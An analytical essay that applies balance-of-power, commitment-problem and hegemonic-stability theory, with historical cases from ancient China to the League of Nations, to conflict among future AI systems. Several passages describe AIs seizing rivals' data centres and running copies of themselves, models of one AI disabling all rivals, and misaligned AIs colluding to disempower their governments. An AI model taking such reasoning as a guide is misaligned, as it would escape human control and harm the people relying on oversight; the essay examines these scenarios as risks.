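Ancient China is a clear example of a balance of power failing. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) compares the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BCE with the European states of 1495 to 1815. In both regions, states fought constantly, made and broke alliances, and had no effective authority above them. Europe stayed divided, but China became one empire.

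For more than three centuries, the balance of power among the Chinese states worked roughly as Waltz would expect. An alliance led by Qi blocked Chu in 656 BC, Jin blocked Chu again in 632, and Wei and Qi later each tried to dominate the others and failed. Qin was one of the weaker great powers until 356, when it began a series of reforms. It replaced nobles with appointed officials, whose authority extended down to individual households. It gave land to every registered man, taxed away nearly everything he produced above subsistence, and introduced universal conscription.

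From 356 to 221 BC, Qin started 51 of the 95 wars that involved a great power, compared with 11 of 161 over the previous three centuries. It won 47 of those 51. Its victims' neighbours responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances, and the three that beat it did not do enough damage to stop its rise.

The six other states attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded while they were fighting. The strategist Zhang Yi told Qin's king that an alliance of the six was impracticable because "even blood brothers fight over money". In 279 BC Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could invade Chu without guarding its rear. Zhao agreed, and Qin attacked Zhao 17 years later.

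It was also unclear for a long time that Qin was the main danger. Qi was the leading power from 341, and Qin only caught up with it in 288. Four years later an alliance crushed Qi, and then everybody could see that Qin was the threat. By then, most of the states that might have resisted Qin were badly weakened.

Qin also used lies and bribes to break up alliances against it. In 312 it offered Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about half a kilometre) to abandon its alliance with Qi. Chu did so, but Qin handed over only 6 li. In 247 an alliance led by a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart.

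By 257 BC, Qin held about half of the territory. In the theory of Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, members' shares of power are most secure when one member has exactly half of the total. In China, half was close to the point where the other six states combined could no longer match Qin. Hui warns against reading too much into such arithmetic, since an alliance still defeated Qin in 247. No later alliance did, and Qin conquered the six states between 230 and 221.

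Hui attributes the survival of Europe's balance of power largely to the weakness of its would-be conquerors. The kings of France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices, so they were usually close to bankruptcy and could seldom hold what they won. Revolutionary France finally introduced conscription and a proper tax system, as Qin had, and by 1810 Napoleon was close to succeeding. He failed partly because France's reforms were so new that they alarmed everyone, while Qin's had improved on familiar methods. Conquered European states were also harder to run than Chinese ones, which Qin could turn into prefectures.

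If this is right, Europe's balance depended a good deal on conquerors gaining little from conquest, and AIs might not have that protection. Napoleon needed troops in Spain to control a hostile population. An AI that seized a rival's data centre could delete the rival and run copies of itself on the same chips, perhaps within hours. The copies would share its goals, so it would need no garrison. The data centre would still need electricity and repairs, and whoever controlled those could make the conquest worthless. But as long as both kept coming, each victory would give the winner more resources for the next, as it did for Qin.

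### Waiting, misjudging and falling behind

Kaufman and colleagues expect balancing to be slow even when the strongest state doesn't sabotage it as Qin did, because each rival gains if others stop that state. Suppose that stopping it is worth $10 billion to each of four rivals and costs $12 billion in total. Together they would spend $12 billion to gain $40 billion. But none of them would spend $12 billion alone to gain $10 billion, and if three of them share the cost, the fourth gains $10 billion without paying. All four may therefore wait for the others to act.

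AIs might be better at solving this problem than kings were. They could agree within seconds on what each should contribute, and if they learn to verify one another's intentions, each could agree to contribute only if the others do. Speed would help less with deciding whom to stop. When several members of a system want to dominate it, weakening one may help another to do so, as the alliance against Qi helped Qin.

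AIs are also harder to compare than armies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A secret cyberattack might also have crippled one side without its knowledge. Two rivals could therefore go to war, each expecting to win.

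Balances can also fail because states struggle to catch up with a successful rival. They can imitate it, but reforms usually hurt powerful people at home, and a state that is losing wars has few resources left for reform. Five of Qin's six rivals had already suffered crushing defeats by the time the danger was obvious. An AI developer can copy a published method in weeks and could catch up even faster by stealing a model. Falling behind should therefore be less permanent than it was for states, unless the follower lacks chips.

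### Why growth breaks promises

Rapid growth can cause war even if everybody sees it coming and nobody misjudges anything. This seems odd at first, because war is destructive, so there should always be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the standard explanation, from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, to conflict between AIs and humans. It applies equally well to conflict between two AIs.

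Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 10. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each can expect 4 from fighting, half of the remaining 8. An even split would give each 5, so both have a reason to prefer peace.

Now suppose that only 1 of the 10 is available this year and the other 9 come later, when one AI has grown strong enough to win nine wars out of ten. That AI can promise today to share the 9 equally. But when they arrive, keeping its word would bring it 4.5, while fighting would bring it about 6.5 on average, which is nine-tenths of the 7.2 that would survive the war. It can threaten war to demand more, and the weaker AI might have to settle for as little as 0.7.

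Even if the growing AI hands over everything available this year, the weaker one may end up with only about 1.7, but it can expect 4 if it attacks now. So it attacks, although an equal split kept to the end would have given each of them 5. The deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it, which is called a commitment problem.

Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and the view of some scholars that Germany went to war in 1914 because Russia was growing stronger. He reports Fearon's argument that rational rivals may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift in power. Sudden shifts are more dangerous, because an immediate concession can't make up for a large later loss. AI abilities sometimes jump without much warning as developers add data and computing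 power, and an AI that could improve itself might produce bigger jumps.

Some compromises would also shift power. Goldstein argues that if an AI demands the right to improve itself, any agreement to let it improve a little also lets it become a little more powerful. It will then be in a stronger position when the agreement comes up for renewal.

The five AIs with 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of all power show how little time there might be. Suppose the strongest doubles its power every three months and the other four double theirs every six. After t months the leader matches the rest combined when

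30 × 2^(t/3) = 70 × 2^(t/6)

which gives t ≈ 7.3. At the start, the two largest rivals are enough to stop the leader. After about three and a half months it takes three of them, and after six months it takes all four, so any one of them can ruin the coalition by staying out. After 7.3 months the leader is stronger than everyone else together.

The leader is therefore easiest to stop at the beginning, when it has 30 per cent of all power and may not have harmed anyone. It could promise, perhaps sincerely, to stop growing at 45 per cent, but by then it would decide for itself whether to keep the promise.

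### Attack time, lag and defence time

Comparing totals leaves out how long an attack takes to prepare. Goldstein and a fellow philosopher, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, have built a model of this. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that one AI reaches the point where it can plan an attack on its rival, and that the rival reaches the same point some time later. The delay is the lag. The leader then needs a certain time to prepare its attack, and the follower needs a certain time to prepare a defence. One AI prevails if

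attack time < lag + defence time

Because the follower starts late, it can lose even if defending is quicker than attacking. Suppose the defence takes 3 days. If the follower lags by 15 days and the attack takes 30, the defence is ready on day 18 and the follower survives. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes 6, the follower loses on day 6, eight weeks before its defence would have been ready.

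Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for some uncertainty about each number and calculate that the probability of a single AI prevailing is about 0.3 per cent with the short lag and slow attack, and almost 100 per cent with the long lag and fast attack. They also show how to get a minimum probability from rough guesses. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defence to take days, might put 90 per cent on the lag being the longest of the three, and another 2 per cent on the lag not being the longest but defence still taking longer than attack. That person should give a single winner a probability of at least 92 per cent.

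These examples illustrate how the model works, and their answers depend entirely on the guesses. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacks will probably take less time than either defences or the lag.

The simple model assumes that an AI which can attack will do so. In later versions each AI weighs the risks, and it usually still attacks unless it would lose a lot by failing, for example because the survivors would retaliate or stop trading with it. More AIs make attack less attractive, since the attacker has to beat all of them. An attacker with an independent 90 per cent chance of beating each rival has a 66 per cent chance of beating all four of four rivals and a 35 per cent chance of beating all ten of ten.

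AIs that don't know whether they are ahead also become more cautious, because one that neglects its defences to plan an attack may be attacked first by a stronger one. This seems to contradict the idea that uncertainty about power causes war, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain that the idea applies to rivals who can make deals, which the AIs they describe cannot do. So whether it is safer for AIs to know one another's strength depends on whether they can make lasting agreements.

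### How far apart the leading AIs are

The lag is the only quantity in the model that people can partly measure today. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), Cotra wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years.

A lag of a few months is short in a commercial race, but it can be long in this model. An attack that took a year to prepare would fail against a follower three months behind, unless the follower's defence took more than nine months, but an attack that took two months would succeed whatever the follower did. There is no sign that any current AI could disable all its rivals in any amount of time, so the balance does not now depend on the gap being small. The size of the gap would start to matter if attack times fell to months or weeks.

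Cotra argues that balances of power might collapse quickly. As in Millidge's argument about doubling times, a lead of a few months matters far more once AI greatly speeds up AI research. A company slightly ahead at that point could soon have AI so strong that "we might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude".

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that the speed of an AI's early growth makes no difference, because both AIs go through that growth and its effects cancel out. They disagree with Cotra less than it seems, since their simple model treats attack time as given, and Cotra's point can be put as a claim that faster growth would shorten the leader's attack time.

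The published gaps may also be the wrong measure, because they compare models that the public can use, while the contest would be between the strongest systems that companies run internally. Cotra considers that a leading company might keep its best AI to itself, which would make it hard for outsiders to know how far ahead it was. Deliberately keeping companies level is also difficult, and Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe.

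### Copies, mergers and shared training

The arithmetic of coalitions is based on the assumption that each AI is a separate player that distrusts the others. This assumption was safe for states, and their fear of one another was a major reason they all survived.

Allied AIs might be able to stop fearing each other by merging. If the AIs with 30 and 25 per cent trained a common successor to pursue an agreed mixture of their goals, and each could check the training, the successor would have 55 per cent and neither AI would have a partner left to worry about. Nobody knows whether this is possible, and the trust needed during the merger may be as hard to get as trust in an ordinary treaty. But states had almost no comparable option, so their history is no reassurance that AIs won't merge.

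Rendall and colleagues observe that AIs able to copy themselves could become far more numerous than people. But the number of AIs is a bad guide to the number of powers unless we know which of them would act together. A million copies of one model could be a single power if they share the same goals, though copies that develop different aims in different jobs might come to check each other.

Similar training could have the same effect on AIs that are not copies. Cotra expects rival countries to train their military AIs in broadly similar ways. She suggests that if both sides' systems turned out badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments. They would not need to share a goal, only to agree that each would be better off without human control. The two AIs might still balance each other, but that balance would no longer protect the humans who had relied on it.

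This is a conjecture about future systems, and similar training need not produce similar aims. Rival companies may want different things from their models, and each has good reason to catch the others' models misbehaving. Naam's suggestion that people use each other's AIs as checks depends on such differences. It would no longer be convincing if all companies trained their models on each other's outputs, or if the models came to treat human control as a shared problem.

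Shared training can also weaken a balance even if the AIs don't cooperate. An attacker that has to find a separate way into each of ten rivals has a poor chance of defeating them all. But if all ten run on similar software with the same flaw, a 90 per cent chance against one could be nearly a 90 per cent chance against all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think more variety among AIs would make it harder for one to disable the rest, though they add that variety might make it harder to align them all by the same method.

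### What might slow the failure down

The figure of 7.3 months depends heavily on the leader growing twice as fast as the others until it outweighs them all combined. If it doubled every five months instead of three, while the others still took six, it would need about three years. If its advantage lasted only six months, because returns diminished or the others learned its methods, it would end up with 120 units of power against their combined 140, and the balance would survive only if all four stayed allied.

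Sceptics expect an advantage in AI to take effect slowly or be short-lived. Rendall and colleagues report the argument that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything, and that spies could soon pass a breakthrough to the other side. Rendall and colleagues also cite Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even against tricks devised by a superintelligence. A state could then remain very hard to conquer, however far behind its AI was. They reply that a mistaken fear of a first strike can still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

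Defence may also improve as both sides invest more. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds one at random. The defender then has a one in ten chance of having repaired the flaw that the attacker uses. If the defender has repaired nine of the ten, that chance rises to nine in ten. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take this point from Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argue that attackers have the advantage when investment is low but may lose it when investment is high. Cheap AI labour could therefore make software much safer, if defenders can use it before attackers do.

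But strong defences would also protect the leader. If an attacker needs twice the defender's strength, the leader in the example must wait 13.3 months before it can defeat the other four. Each further doubling of the defender's advantage would delay this by another six months. But the other four could defeat the leader only in the first 1.3 months. For the next year neither side could win a war, and the four would have to find some other way to stop the leader from growing.

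## Whether order needs one leading power

A balance of power exists to restrain its strongest member, but that member is also the obvious candidate for arbiter. It can already punish most of the others, and it often has the most to lose from disorder. According to hegemonic stability theory, order among states depends on having such a member. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) describes the theory as holding that strong international rules develop more easily when one dominant state has much of the power. If this is also true of AIs, they may not need to build an arbiter, because the leading AI, or the company or state behind it, would keep order for its own reasons.

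### The missing lender

The theory draws heavily on the economist Charles Kindleberger's account of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump of 1929 was so deep and long because no country took responsibility for stabilising the world economy. Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* describes how the crisis spread in 1931. A big bank failed in Vienna. German banks had deposits there and London banks had lent to German ones, so the trouble moved to Berlin and then to London and New York. Investors couldn't tell which other banks were in danger, and their fear spread the crisis further.

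A rich enough lender might have stopped this in Vienna. In Kindleberger's account, a stabilising country keeps its market open to goods that others are desperate to sell, makes long-term loans abroad when business is bad, and lends during a panic when nobody else will. He argued that Britain had done this until 1913 but no longer had the resources by 1929, and that the United States had the resources but was not yet willing to take on the role.

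A leader has to be willing as well as able to keep order, and there may be nobody who is both while leadership is passing from one power to another. A comparable job among AIs might be to repair a flaw they all share before an attacker exploits it in one after another. A newly dominant AI might be able to do this long before it was willing to do it for others.

### Why one large member may pay for everyone

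Financial stability is roughly what economists call a public good, like clean air. Nobody can shut others out of it, and one country can benefit from it without leaving less for the rest. Public goods often go unsupplied because everyone would rather let someone else provide them, as when the four rivals each waited for the others to stop a conqueror. Those rivals were equals, though, and the result can be different if one member of the group is much larger than the others.

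Suppose five AIs could set up a shared defence against rogue systems for $40 billion. The defence is worth $1 billion to each AI for every percentage point of power it holds, or $100 billion in total. If they hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the power, none will pay for it alone, because even the largest would spend $40 billion to get $30 billion of value. But if they hold 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, the largest can pay for all of it and still have a net gain of $10 billion, and the others get the defence without paying.

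The leader can do this out of self-interest. Gilpin (1981) argues in *War and Change in World Politics* that Britain and the United States kept trade open and managed the international monetary system because they profited from it. But in the example the leader's net gain is only 10, while the second-largest AI gains 20 and contributes nothing. If this continues long enough, the leader may help its rivals rise.

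Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes this benevolent strand of the theory from a coercive one, in which the leader makes others contribute. In the example, the leader could collect 30 from the other four and pay only 10 itself. The four would still gain 20 in total, so everyone would be better off than with no defence. But a leader strong enough to collect 30 might also be strong enough to collect 60, which is more than the defence is worth to the four.

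Kindleberger, one of the theory's founders, thought an arbiter above even the leading state would be a better long-term answer than a dominant country. Of the good outcomes he could imagine, the most attractive to him was for countries to give up some economic sovereignty to international institutions, though he also thought this the least likely. He ended the book by calling for institutions "with real authority and sovereignty".

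### Smaller groups and older institutions

Snidal objects that both strands assume states can't act collectively. When the five AIs hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, the defence is worth 55 to the two largest together, so they could split the cost of 40 and both gain. But each must believe the defence will fail without its contribution. If the second-largest expects the third to step in, it may hold back.

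Snidal's formal models suggest that a leader's decline may leave the group better off as a whole and also improve the distribution. For example, suppose a second layer of defence costs another 40 but is worth only half as much as the first. A leader with 50 per cent of all power buys the first layer but not the second, which is worth only 25 to it. The others are used to paying nothing, so the group gains 100 − 40 = 60. Once the leader's share falls to 30 per cent, there is no defence unless several members share the cost. If the four largest agree to share it, they will want both layers, since even the second is worth 45 to them. The group then gains 150 − 80 = 70, but it gains nothing if they can't agree.

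Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, support Snidal's conclusion but think the argument for it is ill-founded, and offer a different model. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, also found that more states generally cooperate as the leader weakens. In their model, the same states meet repeatedly, and the leading state chooses its partners and how much effort to demand from them. A very large leader picks a few partners and demands a lot from them, while a smaller one picks more partners and demands less.

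A treaty limiting the training of dangerous AI would face a similar choice. Strict limits might attract only a few members, leaving the rest of the world unrestricted, while limits loose enough for everyone to accept might permit the dangerous training.

Stone and colleagues call the original theory "rather thoroughly discredited". It generalised from two cases, Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States in the mid-twentieth, and later tests on trade had mixed results. The evidence for it is somewhat stronger on security, where some statistical studies link a single dominant power to the absence of major war, although that link is also contested.

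Another objection, from Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), is that order can outlast the leader that created it. As Stone and colleagues summarise it, states that expect to keep dealing with each other have a reason to keep cooperating after a hegemon declines, and the institutions it built help them do so. Keeping an institution also tends to be cheaper than founding one. Suppose an AI inspectorate costs 45 to set up and 5 a year to run. Perhaps only a leader that values it at 50 would build it, but several smaller members might each be willing to pay 5 to save it.

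Stone and colleagues treat an institution as something that speeds up the game by helping players react sooner to cheating. Written rules make violations easier to recognise, and a standing procedure makes it quicker to organise a response. A player that gains 2 a month by cheating will gain 24 if the others take a year to react, but only 2 if they take a month. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, had no enforcement powers, but it helped its members cooperate by making clear what they expected of one another.

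If Keohane is right, the AIs might need a leader only for long enough to found an institution, which would be much less worrying than needing one forever. But the leader has to want an institution that will outlast its lead, and this may depend on whether it expects to keep that lead. A leader that foresees decline would benefit from rules that protect it later, while one that expects to become unbeatable within a year would be giving up freedom for protection it didn't think it would need.

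### Judging one's own case

Gilpin is less hopeful about such institutions. He argues that the dominant members of any social system impose rules on the others to advance their own interests. The Persian empire set rules for trade between states and mediated disputes among its lesser neighbours. Britain and the United States favoured free trade, which also benefited some other countries. In Gilpin's view, a great power's right to rule rests mainly on winning the last major war. It may also rest on the public goods the power supplies and the values it shares with other states, but he thinks these supports are usually weak or absent.

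A leading AI that acts as arbiter will sooner or later have to judge disputes in which it is involved. Suppose the AIs agree that none of them may secretly train a much stronger successor. If a small AI breaks the rule, the leader might use 1 unit of resources to prevent 3 units of harm to itself, so it enforces the rule. If the leader breaks the rule, it might gain 5 units, and nobody can make it stop. The rule then restrains every AI except the leader, whose violation would be the most dangerous.

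The leader's interests could also distort its judgement of others. It might call a rival's training run unsafe because the rival was catching up, or excuse a similar run by an ally.

Gilpin quotes a speech in which Pericles, the leading politician of ancient Athens, urged the Athenians to reject Sparta's demands. According to Thucydides, Pericles told them that accepting commands from an equal, before any attempt at legal settlement, was slavery. But Athens treated its own allies in much the same way, and they rebelled when it demanded more tribute.

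Scholars disagree about how much a leader's concern for its reputation would restrain it. Stone and colleagues report John Conybeare's argument that hegemons may have the greatest incentive to exploit weaker states, and Joanne Gowa's reply that hegemons might hold back to protect their long-term reputation. Both could be right, depending on how long the leader expects to need that reputation. Suppose a leading AI gains 10 units a year from others' trust and could gain 30 from one large betrayal. If it expects to need their trust for ten years, it does better by behaving well. If it expects to be overtaken in two years, or to be strong enough by then to ignore them, it does better by betraying them. Reputation would therefore least restrain a leader that was about to lose its position or make it permanent.

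### What happens when the leader declines

Order of this kind takes little force to maintain while states agree on which of them is strongest. Gilpin uses "prestige" to mean a reputation for power, and argues that a state with enough prestige can usually get its way without fighting. But reputations lag behind changes in strength. A rising state eventually demands rules and territory to match its new power, while the old leader finds it harder to pay for the commitments it made when it was stronger.

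The leader can try to raise more money, reduce its commitments, or attack the challenger before it grows too strong. Britain mostly reduced its commitments. In the 1890s it gave way to the United States over a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. It made an alliance with Japan in 1902 and settled its quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, which freed it to concentrate on Germany. Gilpin considers this a rather successful retreat, but the First World War still followed.

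Gilpin calls a war over who will govern the system a "hegemonic war". His examples include the war between Athens and Sparta, the Thirty Years' War, the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars. The winner usually writes the next rules, but a war may leave no one strong enough to do so. The Depression happened in the roughly twenty years between the end of Britain's leadership and the start of America's.

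Gilpin presents these as generalisations from history rather than tested laws. If they hold even roughly, a leading power can keep order for a while, but its decline creates a new danger of war. Britain was ahead for most of a century, whereas a leading AI company might be ahead for a few months, so the dangerous transitions could come much more often. AIs are also hard to compare, as Rendall and colleagues pointed out, so it would be difficult for them to agree on a ranking.

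### War in a world with one great power

The period after the Cold War is a more recent test. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a system with the United States as its only great power would be both durable and peaceful. No other state would start a contest for leadership because none could hope to win it. Weaker states would mostly align with the United States, which could settle almost any quarrel by taking sides. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that the United States would disengage.

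Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, replied that the first two decades were far from peaceful. The United States fought in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and was at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended. Those two decades made up less than a tenth of US history but more than a quarter of the country's years at war. Monteiro also compared the three types of system since 1816, counting one "great power year" for every year each great power existed.

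| System | Great power years | Years at war | Share at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar, 1816–1945 | 791 | 143 | 18% |
| Bipolar, 1946–1989 | 88 | 14 | 16% |
| Unipolar, 1990–2011 | 22 | 13 | 59% |

Wohlforth (2012) made the good objection that with only one great power left, the last row is "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". If five great powers take turns fighting small countries, each for one year in five, there is a war every year, but only 20 per cent of great power years are at war. If a single great power fights in three years out of five, the figure is 60 per cent, although the world has two years of peace. By other measures, such as a person's chance of dying in organised violence, Wohlforth thought the period was the most peaceful on record. He was writing a decade before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though it is debatable whether the world was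 still unipolar by then.

Monteiro's account of who gets into these wars is more useful than the percentages. A small state threatened by one great power can often turn to another for protection, but not when there is only one. A small state facing a lone great power also can't be sure what that power will tolerate, so it may arm itself or test the limits, and the great power may respond with force. States with nuclear weapons can deter an attack, so the danger falls mainly on those without them. If the great power loses interest and withdraws, the stronger of the remaining states may fight each other.

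Wohlforth and Monteiro agree that a world with only one great power cannot have a war between great powers, which is true by definition. A leading AI might likewise end rivalry among the most powerful AIs. But small AIs, and humans if they had little power of their own, would be in the position of Monteiro's minor states, safe as long as the leader wanted nothing they were unwilling to give.

### Winning first and keeping order afterwards

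Some people want a leader much stronger than the United States was in the 1990s. The 2025 survey *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and they assume that the builder will be able to control the system. According to the survey, some supporters hope to use this position for diplomacy instead of conquest. They want a group of democracies led by the United States to win the race, or stay clearly ahead, and then press other countries to accept limits on the spread of AI.

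The survey quotes a version of the deal from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept non-proliferation and safety rules. Aschenbrenner expects them to agree because they would know they couldn't win.

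This resembles hegemonic stability theory, since the leader supplies security and other benefits and the followers accept its rules. But the conflict of interest is extreme, because the leader would keep the technology it denied to others and would judge its own compliance. There is also a commitment problem, because China would have to give up its own programme in exchange for a promise that the United States could later break with few consequences. Foreseeing this, China might prefer to sabotage the American programme while it still could.

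The historical cases also offer little reassurance about such a leader. Neither Britain nor the United States could disarm every rival, a limit that Monteiro includes in the definition of a unipolar system. If either power behaved well, that may have been partly because other states could still resist it. A leader with the advantage that the doctrine predicts would already be close to a singleton.

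Rendall and colleagues criticise the race itself and name three dangers. The United States might lose, since at most one side can win. The race might cause a war, partly because it would encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. Humans might also lose control of the AI, which could then end up at the top of the hierarchy instead of the country that built it. They would rather see the United States improve AI safety, both alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to run.

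According to the survey, the doctrine's supporters regard China as a serious contender and don't claim that democracies are sure to win the race, only that they must try because losing would be worse. This argument is reasonable to someone who thinks that a race is unavoidable and that its winner will rule. It is much weaker if either assumption is in doubt, because trying to win could help bring about the race.

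Companies have expected similar leads for themselves. The survey quotes Anthropic telling investors in a pitch that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. But Cotra found a gap of a few months between the top companies in June 2026, and a lead that short would not let one of them guarantee order for the rest.

### When a leader slows down

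A leading company can still try to provide a public good by holding back. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Everyone shares in whatever safety the delay brings, though Anthropic bears much of the burden.

The benefit of the delay may be small. In its December 2026 response to Amodei's post, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or roughly 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks. This estimate covers only the postponement, and the delay might do more good if the extra work makes the next model safer or if other companies follow the example.

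One member of a group can supply a loan more easily than restraint. In 1931, money from one rich country would have helped the banks in Vienna whatever other countries did. But if the leading AI company pauses, the second company can keep going, so the pause can delay the first dangerous AI by no more than the gap between them. If the gap is one month, a six-week pause gains the world at most one month and leaves the leader two weeks behind, without the position that was supposed to make it the arbiter. If all the companies paused for six weeks, the world would gain the full six weeks, but each company would need a way to know that the others had really stopped.

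## Whether the members can enforce the rules together

A leading power that enforces the rules can exempt itself from them. The members could avoid this by enforcing the rules together, with everyone promising to help punish any rule-breaker, however strong. If that worked among AIs, or among the states and companies that control them, they would not need a separate enforcer, and the claim that a lasting balance needs an arbiter would be at least partly wrong.

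### What collective security requires

Collective security is an arrangement in which all members promise to act together against any member that attacks another. In *Power and International Relations* (1962), the political scientist Inis Claude placed it between the balance of power and world government on a scale of centralisation. In a balance of power, each state decides for itself whom to fight. Under a world government, a central authority decides and has the force to act. Under collective security, states keep their own armies but commit them in advance, so that an attacker should face all the other members.

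The members of an alliance agree to fight outsiders, usually with a particular one in mind. In a collective security system, the members can't know beforehand whom they will have to fight, because any of them might turn out to be the aggressor.

In a balance of power, a state's strength matters, not whether it has done anything wrong. Suppose that, of the five AIs with 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of all power, those with 25 and 20 attack the strongest. In a balance of power, the two smallest might stay out and welcome the leader's losses. Under collective security, they would have to defend the leader, giving its side 55 per cent of all power against the attackers' 45.

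The members can enforce the rules together only if they agree on who the aggressor is and are willing to fight it, even if it is a friend or their main supplier. Those that join the fight must have enough combined force to win, and no member can be so strong that all the others together couldn't punish it.

Gathering enough force to stop an attacker can be difficult well before any member holds half of all power. Suppose the AI with 30 per cent attacks the one with 10, and each of the other three has an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping its promise to help. The victim's side outweighs the attacker if the AI with 25 per cent helps or if the other two both do, which has a probability of about 93 per cent. If the shares are instead 45, 20, 15, 12 and 8 per cent, and the strongest attacks the weakest, the victim needs all three helpers and the probability falls to 51 per cent.

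### The League and the United Nations

The League of Nations, founded in 1920, obliged its members to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of its rules, but it could only recommend military action.

In September 1931, Japanese officers blew up a section of railway in Manchuria, blamed the Chinese, and used this as a pretext to occupy the region. The League of Nations sent a commission, but by the time it reported a year later, Japan had already set up a puppet state. The League's Assembly didn't agree that Japan was the aggressor until it endorsed the report in February 1933, 17 months after the explosion, and Japan then left the League. The members also lacked enough force in East Asia, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union belonged to the League and Britain didn't want to fight Japan alone.

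Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in October 1935. The League named the aggressor within days, and Britain and France had the naval power to cut off Italy's army. But they were unwilling to fight Italy because they wanted Mussolini's help against Hitler. The League's sanctions left out oil, Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships, and Italy had won by May 1936.

Almost any state can join the United Nations, but its founders made a concession to the strongest states by letting each of the Security Council's five permanent members veto enforcement, including enforcement against itself. Ruggie (1995) recounts in *The False Premise of Realism* that Franklin Roosevelt at first wanted "four policemen" to keep order region by region, but adopted this hybrid design because he thought the American public would support only a worldwide organisation.

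When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Security Council condemned the attack on the same day. It could do so only because the Soviet Union happened to be boycotting the Council and wasn't there to use its veto. Sixteen countries sent combat troops, though the United States supplied most of them. These forces saved South Korea, but they couldn't defeat the North once China had joined the war on its side.

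Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 met all four conditions. Hardly anyone disputed who the aggressor was. The Soviet Union, which had supplied many of Iraq's weapons, voted to authorise force, and China abstained. A coalition of more than 30 countries, again with mostly American troops, drove Iraq out by the end of February 1991.

Collective enforcement therefore failed against two great powers and succeeded, wholly or partly, against two smaller states. Because the United States did most of the fighting in both successes, they also support the theory that order needs a leader. Four cases can't prove that members will never punish a great power.

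Manchuria may be the most relevant case for AI, because the aggressor faked the evidence and the investigation was slow. In the earlier example of rapid growth, the leading AI needed only 7.3 months to outweigh all its rivals combined. A commission as slow as the League's would have reported after that AI was already supreme.

### The Concert of Europe

A smaller and looser arrangement may be easier to sustain. In November 1815, after defeating Napoleon, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia signed an alliance against renewed French aggression and agreed to keep meeting. France joined them in 1818. The encyclopedia article *Concert of Europe* describes the result as "as much a state of mind as a formal organization". The great powers consulted each other before changing borders and tried not to humiliate one another, but none was automatically obliged to fight. Belgium's revolt against Dutch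 rule in 1830 could easily have led to war among them, but they met in London and agreed to make Belgium independent and neutral.

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1985) explained this as cooperation among states that still fear each other. After a long war against a would-be conqueror, the winners know how much damage another war would do and are used to working together, so each gains less by cheating. Jervis counted only three concerts in modern history. The first lasted from 1815 to 1854 but was strongest until 1822, and the others, in 1919–20 and 1945–46, each lasted about a year. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, notes that other scholars also apply the label to the détente between the superpowers and the early G7, so the count depends on how strictly one defines a concert.

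A concert of AI powers would need agreement among only a few members, and they could consult almost constantly. But if Jervis is right that concerts follow great wars, AI powers might not form one until after a catastrophe. A concert would also protect its members better than it protected outsiders. The European powers could settle Belgium's future without giving the Belgians much say, and a concert of AIs could do the same to humans excluded from it.

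Charles Kupchan and Clifford Kupchan proposed a new European concert in 1991, and Charles Kupchan and Richard Haass have more recently proposed a global one. Such a concert would require today's great powers to give up the unilateral use of force. An essay in Aspenia Online expresses doubt that they would, and raises the question of whether China ever would over Taiwan.

### Whether members can trust the promise

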